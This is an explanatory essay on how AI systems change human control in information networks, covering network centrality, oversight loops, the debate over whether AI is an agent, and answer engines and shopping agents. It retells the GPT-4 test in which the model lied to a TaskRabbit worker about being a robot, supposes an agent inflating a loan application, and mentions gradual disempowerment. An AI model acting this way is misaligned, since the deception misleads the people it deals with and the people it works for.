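# AI systems in information networks: how learning, autonomous decisions and physical action change human control

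## The basic terms of information networks, AI and control

An information network consists of people, documents and machines, and the channels that carry messages between them and so influence what is done. A hospital's network includes doctors, nurses, patient records, laboratory analysers, and the telephones and computers that connect them. A newspaper also relies on an information network, as does a family planning a holiday. For most of history, only the people in these networks could make decisions or compose messages. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as recognising images, using language and planning. AI systems now do work that people used to do, such as choosing which news items a reader sees, writing answers to questions, placing orders and steering vehicles.

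Human control means people's ability to set a system's aims, see what it does, and correct or stop it in time. This ability depends partly on the system's position in a network and partly on what the system can do there. The terms for position come from network science, and most of the terms for control come from engineering. A few terms, especially "autonomy", have different meanings in different fields.

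### Nodes, links and paths

Boucherie (2025), in *Geometry & Geography of Complex Networks*, defines a network as a collection of entities, called nodes, and the connections between pairs of them, called links. A node's degree is its number of links. Among scientific papers, the papers are nodes and the citations are links; on the World Wide Web, pages are nodes and hyperlinks are links. Boucherie reserves the term "information network" for cases like these and treats networks of people and of cables as separate categories. For questions of control, it helps to consider all these networks together, because one message often goes from a person to a machine to a document and back to a person.

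A small company has eight people in two offices. Ana runs the first office, and Ben, Cara and Dev deal only with her. Gita runs the second, and Hal and Ines deal only with her. Finn, a driver, carries messages between the two managers, who never speak directly. The company's network therefore has eight nodes and seven links. Ana has degree four, Gita three, Finn two and everyone else one. Ana is the hub. *Networking* (2011), a statistical physics review of networks, uses that word only for a node whose degree is significantly larger than that of the nodes around it.

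Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. Ben reaches Cara in two steps (through Ana) and Hal in four (through Ana, Finn and Gita). The average over all 28 pairs of people in the company is about 2.4. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes a network's efficiency as roughly the inverse of this average, so information reaches other nodes in few steps in an efficient network.

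Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between others. For a node $i$,

$$b_i = \sum_{s<t} \frac{n_{st}^{i}}{n_{st}}$$

where $n_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between two other nodes $s$ and $t$, and $n_{st}^{i}$ is the number of those paths that go through $i$. The fraction is there because two nodes may have several equally short routes between them. In the company every pair has exactly one, so betweenness is simple counting. Four people work on Ana's side of Finn and three on Gita's, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs who can reach each other only through him. Ana scores 15, Gita 11, and the other five people zero. Finn, with two links, therefore has a higher betweenness than Gita, with three. Degree counts a node's direct contacts, while betweenness is closer to a count of how many other people's contacts depend on it.

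A person positioned between others has power over them. LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality* gives the example of a request that has to pass through several people to reach a university's chancellor. Any of them could delay or block it, but a sender who also has a second channel depends less on each of them. Likewise, if Ana and Gita install a telephone line between their desks, Finn's betweenness drops from 12 to zero, although he keeps both his links. An intermediary is a node that stands between two others and decides what passes. Finn's position has always allowed him to act as one, even if he never held back a letter.

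Links differ, as nodes do. Boucherie notes that most real networks are directed and weighted, meaning that influence may run only one way and some links carry more of it than others. Hemmatian and colleagues point out that in a mixed network, where both people and AI systems are active members, links between two people, between a person and an AI system, and between two AI systems differ in how much they carry, how fast, how faithfully, how visibly and with how much trust. Two AI systems can exchange messages quickly and with almost no loss, but a person's attention limits what gets through between a person and an AI system. The historian Yuval Noah Harari claims that AI is a member of the network, while earlier technologies were only tools in it. Calling an AI system a node does not imply agreement with him, because a filing cabinet is also a node.

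### What earlier layers changed

A layer is a set of systems that messages pass through on their way between other parts of the network. The postal service and the telephone network are both layers. New layers have mostly been added on top of old ones without replacing them, and each has changed the shape of the network in its own way.

Written records allowed people to read a message long after it was written. An official could learn from a clay tablet how much grain a farmer had delivered years earlier, without ever meeting the scribe. Documents became nodes that could connect people who never met or even lived in the same century. When scribes copied by hand, each new copy cost about as much as the last and differed slightly from its original. The printing press, which spread through Europe from the middle of the fifteenth century, made copies cheap and nearly identical, so one author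 could be linked to thousands of readers who could all turn to the same page. Printers, and the censors who licensed them, gained a great deal of betweenness.

The length of a path through an information network can be measured in steps or in time, and one can change without the other. Before the electric telegraph of the nineteenth century, a message travelled no faster than the horse or ship that carried it, except by signal fire or semaphore tower. The telegraph cut the delay on long links from days to minutes but left the number of steps much the same. The sender still handed the text to a clerk, who passed it to another clerk, who gave it to a messenger.

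Radio and television created larger hubs than had existed before. Title 47 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on communications, defines broadcasting as the dissemination of radio communications that the sender intends the public to receive. A broadcasting station has links to millions of people, and nearly all of these links carry information outwards. The audience receives the same thing at the same moment and cannot answer through the same channel.

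The internet made communication two-way again. Boucherie distinguishes the Internet, the physical infrastructure of routers and servers, from the World Wide Web, the pages and the connections between them. Together they let anyone with a connected machine send as well as receive, and far more people publish than any reader could follow. Readers' time is now scarce, as printing presses and broadcasting licences once were, so a person or a system has to choose what readers see.

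### Layers that carry and layers that act

A passive layer delivers what it receives to the recipient the sender named. Lawmakers have had to define this idea carefully because they did not want to hold a telephone company responsible for what its customers say. The European Union's Digital Services Act, in the Council of the European Union's final text, exempts a "mere conduit" from liability for the information it transmits if the provider does not start the transmission, select its recipient, or select or modify the information. The provider may store the information briefly and automatically, but only to carry out the transmission. The U.S. Code similarly defines telecommunications as sending information the user chooses between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content".

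An active layer selects, changes or originates messages. Finn is a passive layer as long as he delivers every envelope sealed. He selects messages if he leaves behind letters he thinks are unimportant, changes one if he opens a letter and softens its wording, and originates one if he writes a letter himself and signs it with Gita's name. In software, spam filters select messages, translation programs and automatic summarizers change them, and chatbots originate them when they compose replies.

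Selection is the easiest of these to overlook because it can leave every message unchanged. The Digital Services Act applies the term "recommender system" to a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to its users or to determine the order and prominence in which they see it. A reader with time for ten items out of a thousand will see the ten at the top, so whatever ranks the items effectively decides what that person reads.

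The word "active" describes what a layer does, not how advanced its technology is. A newspaper editor with a pencil is an active layer, while a telephone network run by sophisticated computers can be passive. A single service can also be both. An email provider may deliver one message unchanged, move another to the spam folder, and suggest a reply to a third. In *Machines and Influence*, Yadav (2021) divides what AI systems do in an information environment into sensing (capturing and processing information) and shaping (generating and delivering it). An active layer built on AI usually needs both, because it has to collect information about its readers before it can choose messages to suit them.

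### Learning, choosing actions and moving things

What an AI system can do from its place in a network depends on three capacities.

The first is learning from data. A programmer could write a spam filter as a list of rules, such as blocking every message that contains the word "lottery". A learning filter instead starts with a number for each word, called a parameter. It guesses whether a message is spam, and a procedure measures the error against a label that people have already given the message, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the error smaller next time. After many thousands of messages, the parameters reflect patterns that nobody wrote down and that nobody may be able to read from the numbers.

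An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions through software or machines. Suppose Ana asks an agent to find an hour when five people can meet, and to book a room. It reads the five calendars, proposes a time, is turned down, proposes another and makes the booking. Delegation means giving a system authority to decide or act on someone's behalf, as Ana did when she set the goal and let the agent choose the steps.

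An actuator is a part, such as a motor or a brake, that turns a signal into physical movement. With actuators, a message can lift a crate or turn a wheel. If that movement breaks someone's leg, the injury can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup.

A system can have one of these capacities without the others. A simple thermostat opens and closes a heating valve but learns nothing. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves using rules that, according to Yadav, its engineers had built into its chips, and a person had to move the pieces. A program that sorts photographs may have learned everything it does but pursue no goal over several steps. A self-driving car needs all three capacities.

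"Learning" also covers several processes that differ in who can change what. In training, a developer sets a system's parameters before people use it. A later update changes the parameters again or replaces the system with a new version, which changes its behaviour for everyone who uses it. Memory kept during use doesn't change the parameters. The system stores text or data, such as a note that Ana likes short letters, and reads it back the next time she asks for one. Ana can remove the note's effect by deleting it, but she can't delete what the system learned in training, because that isn't stored in any single place in the parameters and only the developer can retrain the system.

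Systems can update more often than every few months. Yadav distinguishes offline learning, in which a system trains on a collected batch of data while it is not making decisions, from online learning, in which it learns from each item as it arrives. A news feed that adjusts its parameters after every click learns online. Such a system trains while it is in use, but its parameters are still distinct from its stored notes.

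### Control as a circuit

Control has four steps: setting an aim, observing what happens, comparing it with the aim, and correcting any difference. The last three steps then repeat. A person steering a bicycle repeats them several times a second without noticing. With a thermostat, someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, a sensor measures 18, the device detects the difference, and the heating runs until the room reaches 20.

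Such a circuit is a kind of feedback loop, meaning any circuit in which a system's output changes its later input. Many feedback loops have no aim. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl because each sound from the loudspeaker goes back into the microphone and comes out louder.

Suppose Ana has an AI agent answer customers' letters. She sets the aim, which is to send polite replies within two days and give no refund above 100 euros. She observes by reading a sample of the replies or a log of the refunds, compares them with the aim, and corrects by changing the instructions, withdrawing the agent's access to the bank account or switching it off. She loses control if any one of these steps fails. For example, the log may leave out the refunds, or she may have no way to cancel one. She also has to make the correction before the harm occurs. At 100 kilometres an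 hour, a car travels about 56 metres while its driver takes one second to notice an error and another to react.

Human oversight is the monitoring, approving, overriding and stopping by which people exercise control over a running system. Theories of supervision deal with what it takes to do this well; the basic vocabulary only records where the person stands:

- A person is in the loop if the system waits for approval of each action. The agent drafts a refund, and nothing happens until Ana presses a button.
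- A person on the loop watches and may intervene. The agent announces each refund and pays it after an hour unless Ana objects.
- A person out of the loop does neither. The agent pays, and Ana may read about it at the end of the month.

One system can work in all of these ways at once, for example with a person out of the loop for small refunds and in it for large ones. A person can also be out of one loop but still part of another. Nobody approves each click of a thermostat, but the person who turns the dial is part of a slower loop around the fast one. Similarly, Ana can leave every refund to the agent and still control the monthly limit.

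### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers and philosophers mean different things by autonomy. Machine autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person deciding each step. It does not require the machine to have wishes, so a washing machine that runs its programme alone has a fair amount of it. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on their own aims.

A machine can have more autonomy without its user having less control. A wheelchair that steers itself around obstacles has more autonomy than one that needs a push, and it may let its user go where she wants without asking for help. A person can also have little control over how he uses a system that has little autonomy. Someone scrolling through a video feed makes every movement by hand, so the system takes few steps without him, yet he may realise after two hours that he had meant to spend the evening on something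 else.

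## Whether AI is a new kind of participant or another tool

A washing machine has some autonomy but is still considered a tool. Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI systems are different and have joined the information network as members alongside people. His critics dispute different points. Some say AI is a tool like any other. Others think it is a powerful but ordinary technology, that it works more like a market than a mind, or that objects have always taken part in society.

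### Harari's argument

Harari starts from the idea that strangers can cooperate in large groups if they share stories and keep records. People pass stories to one another, and documents can link people who never meet. But a tax register does nothing until someone reads it, and two registers can't produce a third by themselves. So before computers, every chain in the network included people, who passed messages directly or through documents.

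Harari claims that earlier inventions left the decisions to people. A bomb doesn't choose its target. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he gives the example of the printing press, which could copy the Bible but couldn't write a commentary on it.

A computer can now take in information and make a decision without a person. In *Nexus*, Harari says computers already make decisions about mortgages, job applications and prison sentences, and produce new ideas in music and medicine. He concludes that "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent." By "agent" he means anything that makes decisions by itself, even a system that makes a single decision and stops.

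If computers can make decisions and compose messages, a chain of communication no longer needs a person at every other step. A computer can write to a person, as a chatbot does, or send its output directly to another computer. Harari imagines one program that posts a false news story, a second that detects and blocks it, and a third that misclassifies the burst of activity as a political crisis and sells shares. In his example, other trading programs also sell, and prices fall within seconds, before anyone has worked out what happened.

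He bases his conclusion about control on where these systems are used. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview for the magazine *Noema*, he told Gardels that the best corporate lawyer in America would be helpless on the savannah but is more powerful inside the legal system than all the lions in the world. He thinks AI systems gain power in the same way once banks, armies and hospitals put them to work as "AI bureaucrats". A company could switch off one faulty system, but nobody could shut down all the world's healthcare, schools and armed forces to get rid of the AI inside them.

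### A refused loan

Harari uses loans as an example, and they are a good test of his argument because lenders scored applicants with simple points tables decades before they used machine learning.

Suppose Ana, who runs one of the small company's two offices, wants to borrow 40,000 euros for a second van. Her AI agent fills in a bank's application form from the company's accounts. The bank's model, which learned from 200,000 earlier loans, estimates a 12 per cent chance that the company will default. A program compares this estimate with the bank's limit, and a language model writes the refusal letter. Nobody at the bank sees the application. Every link in the chain between Ana's request and the letter connects one computer to another, as Harari describes.

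The limit came from people, however. The bank's managers reckon that a loan like this earns 3,000 euros if the customer repays it and costs 27,000 if the customer defaults. If $p$ is the probability of default, lending pays on average when

$$(1-p)\times 3{,}000 > p\times 27{,}000$$

which is true when $p$ is below 10 per cent. At 12 per cent the bank would lose an average of 600 euros per loan. So people decided what the model should predict, what each outcome was worth and how much risk to accept. But nobody decided to refuse Ana. Her score may reflect some pattern in the old loans, perhaps that companies that had recently moved and paid their suppliers late in the month defaulted more often. No one at the bank wrote that rule down, and no one may know that the model follows it.

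People who argue about whether AI is an agent may be asking whether a model has a purpose of its own, whether it affected an outcome that no person chose, or whether anyone is still accountable for that outcome. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

### Whether the model has aims of its own

Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* (2025), a review of Harari's book, objects that Harari gives AI an agency and intent it doesn't possess. It says that an AI system without a quantity to maximise is about as useful as a computer showing its screensaver. This is right about the bank's model, which has no interest in the bank's profits or in Ana. If the bank had trained the same program on late fees instead of defaults, the program would have picked out the customers who pay the most late fees.

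Harari concedes part of this. In *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Robinson notes that Harari accepts that "goal" is a troublesome word for a system with no desires. Robinson also retells Harari's best-known example. In a test of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, the testers gave it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. It couldn't solve the puzzle, so it asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it answered no and claimed to have poor eyesight. The testers had set the aim but hadn't told the system to lie.

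Ana's AI agent is more like GPT-4 in this test than the bank's model is. The bank's model produces one number and stops, so it has no intermediate aims. The agent chooses steps, and one might be to overstate the company's turnover to make approval more likely. Ana still set the overall aim, as critics can point out, but a loan officer also works towards aims the bank has set, so this doesn't neatly separate tools from participants.

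The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that a system can be an agent without being intelligent. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he writes that language models act successfully in the world without understanding anything, and that this combination is what is new about them. Floridi and Jeff Sanders had already set out three conditions for an artificial agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), none of which requires a mind. The agent has to respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which it responds.

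By that standard, one copy of the bank's model could count as an agent while another does not. If one bank freezes the model after training, it responds to applications but can't alter its rules. If a second bank lets the same model update itself after every repayment, it comes much closer to being an agent. Floridi's account therefore focuses on how a bank runs its model, which an inspector can check much more easily than whether the model "really" decides.

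### Outcomes that nobody chose

Harari's strongest evidence is the effect of social media algorithms. He told Gardels that companies had instructed their algorithms to keep people on the site for longer, and the algorithms found that hatred and fear did this well. Nobody at Facebook or YouTube had asked for outrage. He presents this as the result of a company letting an agent act on its own. But an algorithm with no aims at all could produce the same result. This requires only a target that can be reached in many ways and a search that finds one its designers didn't foresee. The refusal of Ana's loan came about in the same way.

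It is also less new than Harari suggests. He is right that bombs don't choose their victims, but a landmine kills whoever steps on it, including people its owner never meant to harm. The French sociologist Bruno Latour built a theory on gentler examples of this kind. In one, hotel managers had trouble getting guests to leave their keys at the desk. They tried polite requests and signs, with mixed success, and then attached a heavy metal weight to each key. Guests who had ignored the signs handed in their keys because the weights made their pockets bulge.

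In Latour's actor-network theory, anything that makes a difference to what others do is an actor, whether or not it has intentions. His *Reassembling the Social* (2005) uses the term "mediator" for anything that changes what it carries, which includes an active layer in an information network. On his view, Harari's point that a technology can be a member of a network is not new, because hotel-key weights, door-closers and speed bumps were already members.

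This is a good reply to the claim that AI is the first non-human participant, but it leaves out a difference that matters for control. The people who built the bank's model, and those who run it, may be unable to state the rule it follows. The hotel manager, by contrast, knew what the weight would do, and any guest could see why it was there. Even the maker of a landmine can state exactly what sets it off. A lender in the 1970s who used a points table to refuse Ana a loan could have shown her which line led to the refusal.

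In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that the debate about intelligent agents rests on a misconception of what large models are. They class these models with markets, bureaucracies and libraries, which let people use what others know. A market price condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number. A bureaucracy sorts citizens into categories that officials can handle. A large model condenses an enormous body of human writing and images into a form that others can use.

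The comparison is meant for language models, but it also fits the bank's much smaller model, which condenses 200,000 loans into one percentage and, like a price or a category, drops most of the detail. If Ana's largest customer signed a five-year contract last week, the form has nowhere to record it. Markets also produce results that nobody chose, as when savers bring down a bank by each trying to protect their own money.

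The comparison with markets and bureaucracies works less well when AI replaces the traders and clerks who do the work. A clerk who notices the five-year contract can telephone a supervisor, but no one at Ana's bank is in a position to notice it. Language models are trained on human writing, but they can do more than summarise what people know. If developers give a model access to a browser and a bank account, it will also carry out tasks.

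### Who answers for the refusal

Some critics think the word "agent" is itself harmful. *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, from the business newsletter Electe, is a polemic with no research, but it makes a fair point about outrage on social media. Outrage was a means of raising revenue, a goal that people chose, and calling the algorithm an alien intelligence excuses those people from responsibility.

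Calling an AI system a tool doesn't keep the people behind it answerable either. Suppose Ana complains that the bank refused her a loan. The branch manager tells her that the computer refused it. The data scientists reply that they only fitted the model to the records, and the directors that they only approved a limit of 10 per cent. The refusal letter, written by a language model, gives "insufficient trading history" as the reason. This may be false, because the language model had only her application and the word "refused", not the calculation behind her score. Ana can still sue the bank, which is legally a single body, but she has nobody to turn to who can find out why it refused her and has the authority to change the decision.

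Floridi and Sanders argue that an artificial agent can be the source of a harm, and so something people should repair or remove, without being a fit target for blame. Blame stays with people, and which people depends on what they were in a position to know and do. This can differ greatly between two organisations that use identical software.

Harari reports such a disagreement about Israel's use of AI to find bombing targets in Gaza. He told Gardels that everyone he spoke to agreed the software sped up the search, but some said officers followed its suggestions with very little review, while others said analysts thoroughly checked the evidence on every target. He didn't know which to believe and thought practice had probably varied during the war. If the first account is right, the officers had effectively handed over the decision, whereas if the second is right, the software gave them leads.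 The software is the same in both accounts, so any conclusion about its agency would be the same too.

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor spend little time on whether a model is an agent. They restated their argument that September in a newsletter of the same name. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but call it "normal" because they think these effects will arrive the way those of other general-purpose technologies did. Developers build a model and turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change around it. They argue that each stage takes time, and that both harm and benefit come only when someone puts a system to use.

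This gives people many places to intervene. Ana's bank can decline to buy the model, use it only for loans below 10,000 euros, or have an officer read every refusal. A regulator can demand reasons. These limits are all outside the model, so making the model cleverer doesn't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that controlling AI doesn't look especially hard and doesn't require first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's aims match those of people.

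Their evidence that change will be gradual is mostly that people have been slow to adopt AI. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 11 per cent of doctors in 2023 and about 12 per cent in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of the pace since then. Slow adoption across the economy also doesn't help Ana, whose bank has already adopted the model.

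Critics have objected to the essay's logic as well as its evidence. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the Industrial Revolution, which mainly mechanised manual and very repetitive work, with what Narayanan seems to expect, which is that AI will take over most of the decisions of an executive such as Tim Cook of Apple. The post suggests that calling this normal leaves the word with little meaning. In May 2026, Thompson (2026) still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

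Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended the framework. *At a glance*, the index of AI as Normal Technology, lists a June 2026 essay on coding agents whose title states that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. With others, they also wrote a paper on evaluating AI agents that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy. The difference would matter to Ana. A scoring system might be right about 95 applicants in 100 and still give her company 9 per cent on Monday and 12 per cent on Tuesday because her agent listed the same invoices in a different order.

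AI can be treated as normal and still be regulated. The legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, a journal that reviews recent legal research, notes that its argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. The essay also admits that its whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves repeatedly.

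Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Harari that an AI system's power depends on the institution around it. Harari expects AI systems to take over institutions from within, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to keep setting limits on them. Nobody can settle this disagreement by studying the AI systems alone.

### What matters whichever side is right

The bank can lose some control over its lending whether the model is an agent, a tool or a kind of market. It learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the companies it refused would have repaid. If the model is wrong about firms like Ana's, the bank won't see the mistake in new repayment records, and a model trained on those records will keep making it. Applicants who learn what raises a score may also rearrange their accounts to raise their own, which changes what the score measures.

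The bank's position in the network matters too. If one bank refuses Ana, she can try another. But if all five banks in her town buy their scores from the same company, that company sits between every local borrower and every local lender, and one error affects her application at each bank. Even if each bank has a diligent officer who checks refusals, all five officers may defer to the same score. In chains of AI systems, the time between steps is too short for a person to act, and errors pass from one system to the next. Researchers can study these effects in experiments on mixed groups of people and machines.

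A mistake can do more harm when a program controls physical equipment. Suppose Ana does get her van, and the lender has fitted it with a switch that stops the engine from starting after a missed payment. If a program records an on-time payment as missed, Finn is stranded with the company's deliveries, whether or not the program counts as an agent.

### What each position predicts about control

If AI has only the aims that people give it, changing the aim should be enough to change the result. The bank could retrain its model with a penalty for each customer wrongly refused, and refusals should then fall where the bank expects. This view looks weaker if each new target produces another unwanted side effect, as happened when social media companies aimed for longer visits.

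Farrell and his colleagues would look at who owns the technology and whose knowledge it condenses. Societies set up courts, auditors and trade unions to control markets and bureaucracies, usually after long fights, and didn't need to know whether markets or bureaucracies had minds. On this view, large models will need institutions of their own.

Latour's theory implies that control is spread across the whole lending process. Removing the model wouldn't give loan officers back the control they had twenty years ago, because the forms, the limit and the staff's habits have all changed to fit the model. Floridi worries about a related process he calls enveloping, in which people reshape their surroundings so that machines can work in them, as a factory does when it builds a cage around a robot. He would expect the bank to lose control gradually as it stopped asking applicants about anything the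 model couldn't use.

Harari differs most clearly from Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose the bank discovers after ten years that its model has wrongly refused thousands of sound companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that the bank, its regulator or a court can restrict or withdraw the model, because the authority to lend always lay outside it. Harari would expect the bank to find that its experienced loan officers have left, that its competitors answer applications in seconds, and that it can no longer do without the model. Other writers call this kind of slow loss of control gradual disempowerment, and it could happen even if every bank kept a working off switch.

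## How AI systems come between people and information

Ana encountered an AI system when she applied for a loan, but most people encounter them more often when looking for information. Suppose Finn, the company's driver, wants a waterproof camera for his holiday and will pay up to 400 euros. Sixty online shops sell one that would suit him. The kind of system he searches with affects how much of the choice he makes himself.

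### One camera, four arrangements

Finn types "waterproof camera under 400 euros" into a search engine. The engine has already indexed the shops' pages, and it ranks the ones that match. He sees ten links, along with ads from sellers who bid for the space. In practice the engine has hidden the other fifty shops, although he could scroll down to them or reword his query. He opens three of the ten links. Each link names its shop, so he can check the price, warranty and returns policy on the seller's own page. If a shop lists the wrong price, the shop can correct it, and Finn can look at another in the meantime. But he can't check why the engine ranked one shop first and another thirty-first.

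A ranked feed selects posts for people without a search query. After Finn watches two videos about snorkelling, a camera review appears in his feed. The platform picked it from thousands of posts, using a prediction based on his earlier clicks. Finn has no query to reword, and the screen doesn't show which cameras the feed left out. He can still see who wrote the review and find out whether the manufacturer paid her. The reviewer can correct a mistake in her post, and readers can point one out in the comments, but only the platform can change a ranking that favours bad reviews.

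Third, an AI system can write an answer. In *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026) call a system an "answer engine" if it retrieves current web pages and uses a language model to write an answer from them. Suppose it retrieves eight pages and writes that a camera is waterproof to 15 metres and costs about 350 euros. The system has chosen the pages, the facts to take from them and the wording. It may have left out a reviewer's warning that the seal fails after a year, and it may have added something false, such as the depth rating of a more expensive model from the same manufacturer.

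Finn can find the mistake by opening the answer's sources if it cites them, but if the model answered from its training alone, there is no particular page to check. Errors in the answer are also harder to correct than errors on the pages in a list of links. All eight pages may be right, so no publisher would have anything to fix. Finn can tell the chatbot that the depth is wrong, but this may correct only his own conversation, and the next person may read the same error until the operator changes the system.

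Finally, Finn could tell an AI agent to buy a waterproof camera for under 400 euros that will arrive by Friday. The agent checks twelve shops, compares three offers and buys one. Finn, who looked at three shops himself when he used the search engine, no longer looks at any. He can read the receipt, and a log of the comparison if the agent keeps one, but the log will list only the offers the agent found, which exclude those of a local dealer who doesn't put his stock online. Mistakes can now cost Finn money too, because if the agent confused "splash-proof" with "waterproof", he may have to persuade the seller to take back a camera that matches the order.

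### How an agent reaches a shop

An agent can use a shop's website through a browser, as a person would. Meta's personal agent Muse does this from a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. According to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026), the security company DataDome examined a sample of Muse's requests and found that 8.9 per cent went to sensitive pages, such as those for logging in, paying or filling in forms.

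Protocols, shared rules for how programs exchange messages, offer a more direct route. Rondina and colleagues describe two of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) so that AI applications could reach many tools and data sources through one kind of connection. A camera shop that supports MCP runs a program, called a server, that lists and describes its tools, perhaps "search stock" and "place order". Finn's agent reads the list, sends a search with a maximum price of 400 euros, and receives the matching models, prices and delivery dates as structured data. It then calls the ordering tool in the same way.

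Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed and later gave to the Linux Foundation, is for communication between agents. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file that describes what the agent can do. Finn's agent might read the card of a courier's agent and ask for delivery on Friday, and the two could exchange several messages before settling on a time.

Both protocols standardise the exchange, but each shop decides what to offer through it. If the shop's stock tool provides prices but no returns policy, the agent can't compare returns policies unless it looks elsewhere. Finn might have noticed on a web page that the policy was missing, but he never sees the data that passes between the two programs.

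### Whether agents form a new layer

Rondina and colleagues argue that AI agents are a structurally distinct layer between people and online services. They compare agents with four older layers: the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine; search engines; social media; and "super apps" such as WeChat, which combine messaging, payments and other companies' services. They compare the layers on six dimensions: who makes the selection, whether people can identify the source, how people interact with the system, whether the output existed beforehand, how the operator earns money, and who sets the rules. They consider a layer distinct if it introduces something new on at least one of these dimensions.

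This test is too easy to pass, since all five layers in the paper's own table pass it. Search engines were new on four of the six dimensions, and agents are new on five. Search engines, for example, gave people a ranked choice and sold advertising by auction according to what people were looking for. The paper accepts that such a count proves little and bases its argument on two changes. AI systems generate their output, whereas older layers delivered something that already existed. Agents also make the final selection, which people used to make themselves.

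A generated answer may not match any existing page, which distinguishes it from the results of older search engines. A list of links may be badly ranked and full of advertisements, but each link leads to a page that exists whether or not anyone searches for it.

The point about selection is less clear-cut. Long before people had chatbots, Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button took them straight to the top result without showing them a list. But they could still see the site's name and decide whether to buy anything there, whereas Finn's agent makes the choice and also acts on it.

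The paper uses "AI agent" broadly enough to include plain chatbots, and most of its evidence comes from chatbots and answer engines. But a chatbot may only generate text, while an agent that buys a camera acts for the user by ordering an existing product. These two changes affect Finn differently. Generated text is harder for him to check, whereas an agent that completes the purchase removes the moment when he would have checked. The paper finds only a change of degree in who sets the rules. A company decides how its agent behaves, much as Google decides how its search engine ranks pages.

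### A thousand readers and one assistant

AI agents can change the shape of a network. If 1,000 readers each use five of 100 websites directly, the network has 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 links, and an average site has 50 readers. If all the readers instead use a single AI assistant that reads every site, the network has one link for each reader and one for each site, or 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 links. Readers gain from this because each could reach five sites before and can now reach all 100 in two steps.

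The assistant's operator gains more. All 100,000 pairs of a reader and a site (1,000 × 100) now connect only through its node. It can record what every reader asks, charge readers or sites for access, and move readers from one site to another with a single change to its ranking. A site that the operator drops loses all its readers at once, rather than one at a time as before. Errors also spread further. A false statement about a camera's warranty could mislead about 50 people if it appeared on one average site, but 1,000 if it came from the assistant.

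The direct network is an idealisation, since people have long relied on search engines to find sites. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that Google sent nearly 90 per cent of the search traffic received by customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. But a reader who finds a good site through Google can bookmark it and return directly. If an AI assistant summarises the site instead, the reader may never learn its name, so that direct link doesn't form.

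Competition would weaken the operator's position. With five assistants, each serving 200 readers and connected to all the sites, the network has 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 links, and each assistant stands between 20,000 reader-site pairs instead of 100,000. If every reader uses two assistants, there are 2,500 links. Readers can then switch if one assistant fails or misleads them, and they can notice when the two give different answers.

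This protection is weaker if all five assistants use the same search index, because every path then passes through it, as with the shared credit score used by the banks in Ana's town. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon now use crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) to build their own indexes, which makes them less dependent on Google, Bing and Brave. Rondina and colleagues add that open protocols and freely downloadable models let more organisations become intermediaries. Readers can then choose between intermediaries, but they still depend on one.

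### What it means that bots request most web pages

Much of the evidence about automated traffic comes from Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of more than 20 per cent of the web. In June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people in web traffic. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5 per cent of requests for web pages. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported that more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites was still automated, with AI agents as the fastest-growing part.

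Cloudflare counts HTTP requests, the messages a browser or other program sends to ask a server for a file. The 57.5 per cent figure covers only requests for HTML, the file that contains a page's text and structure. A person's browser then requests images, fonts and scripts as well, while a crawler may request only the HTML.

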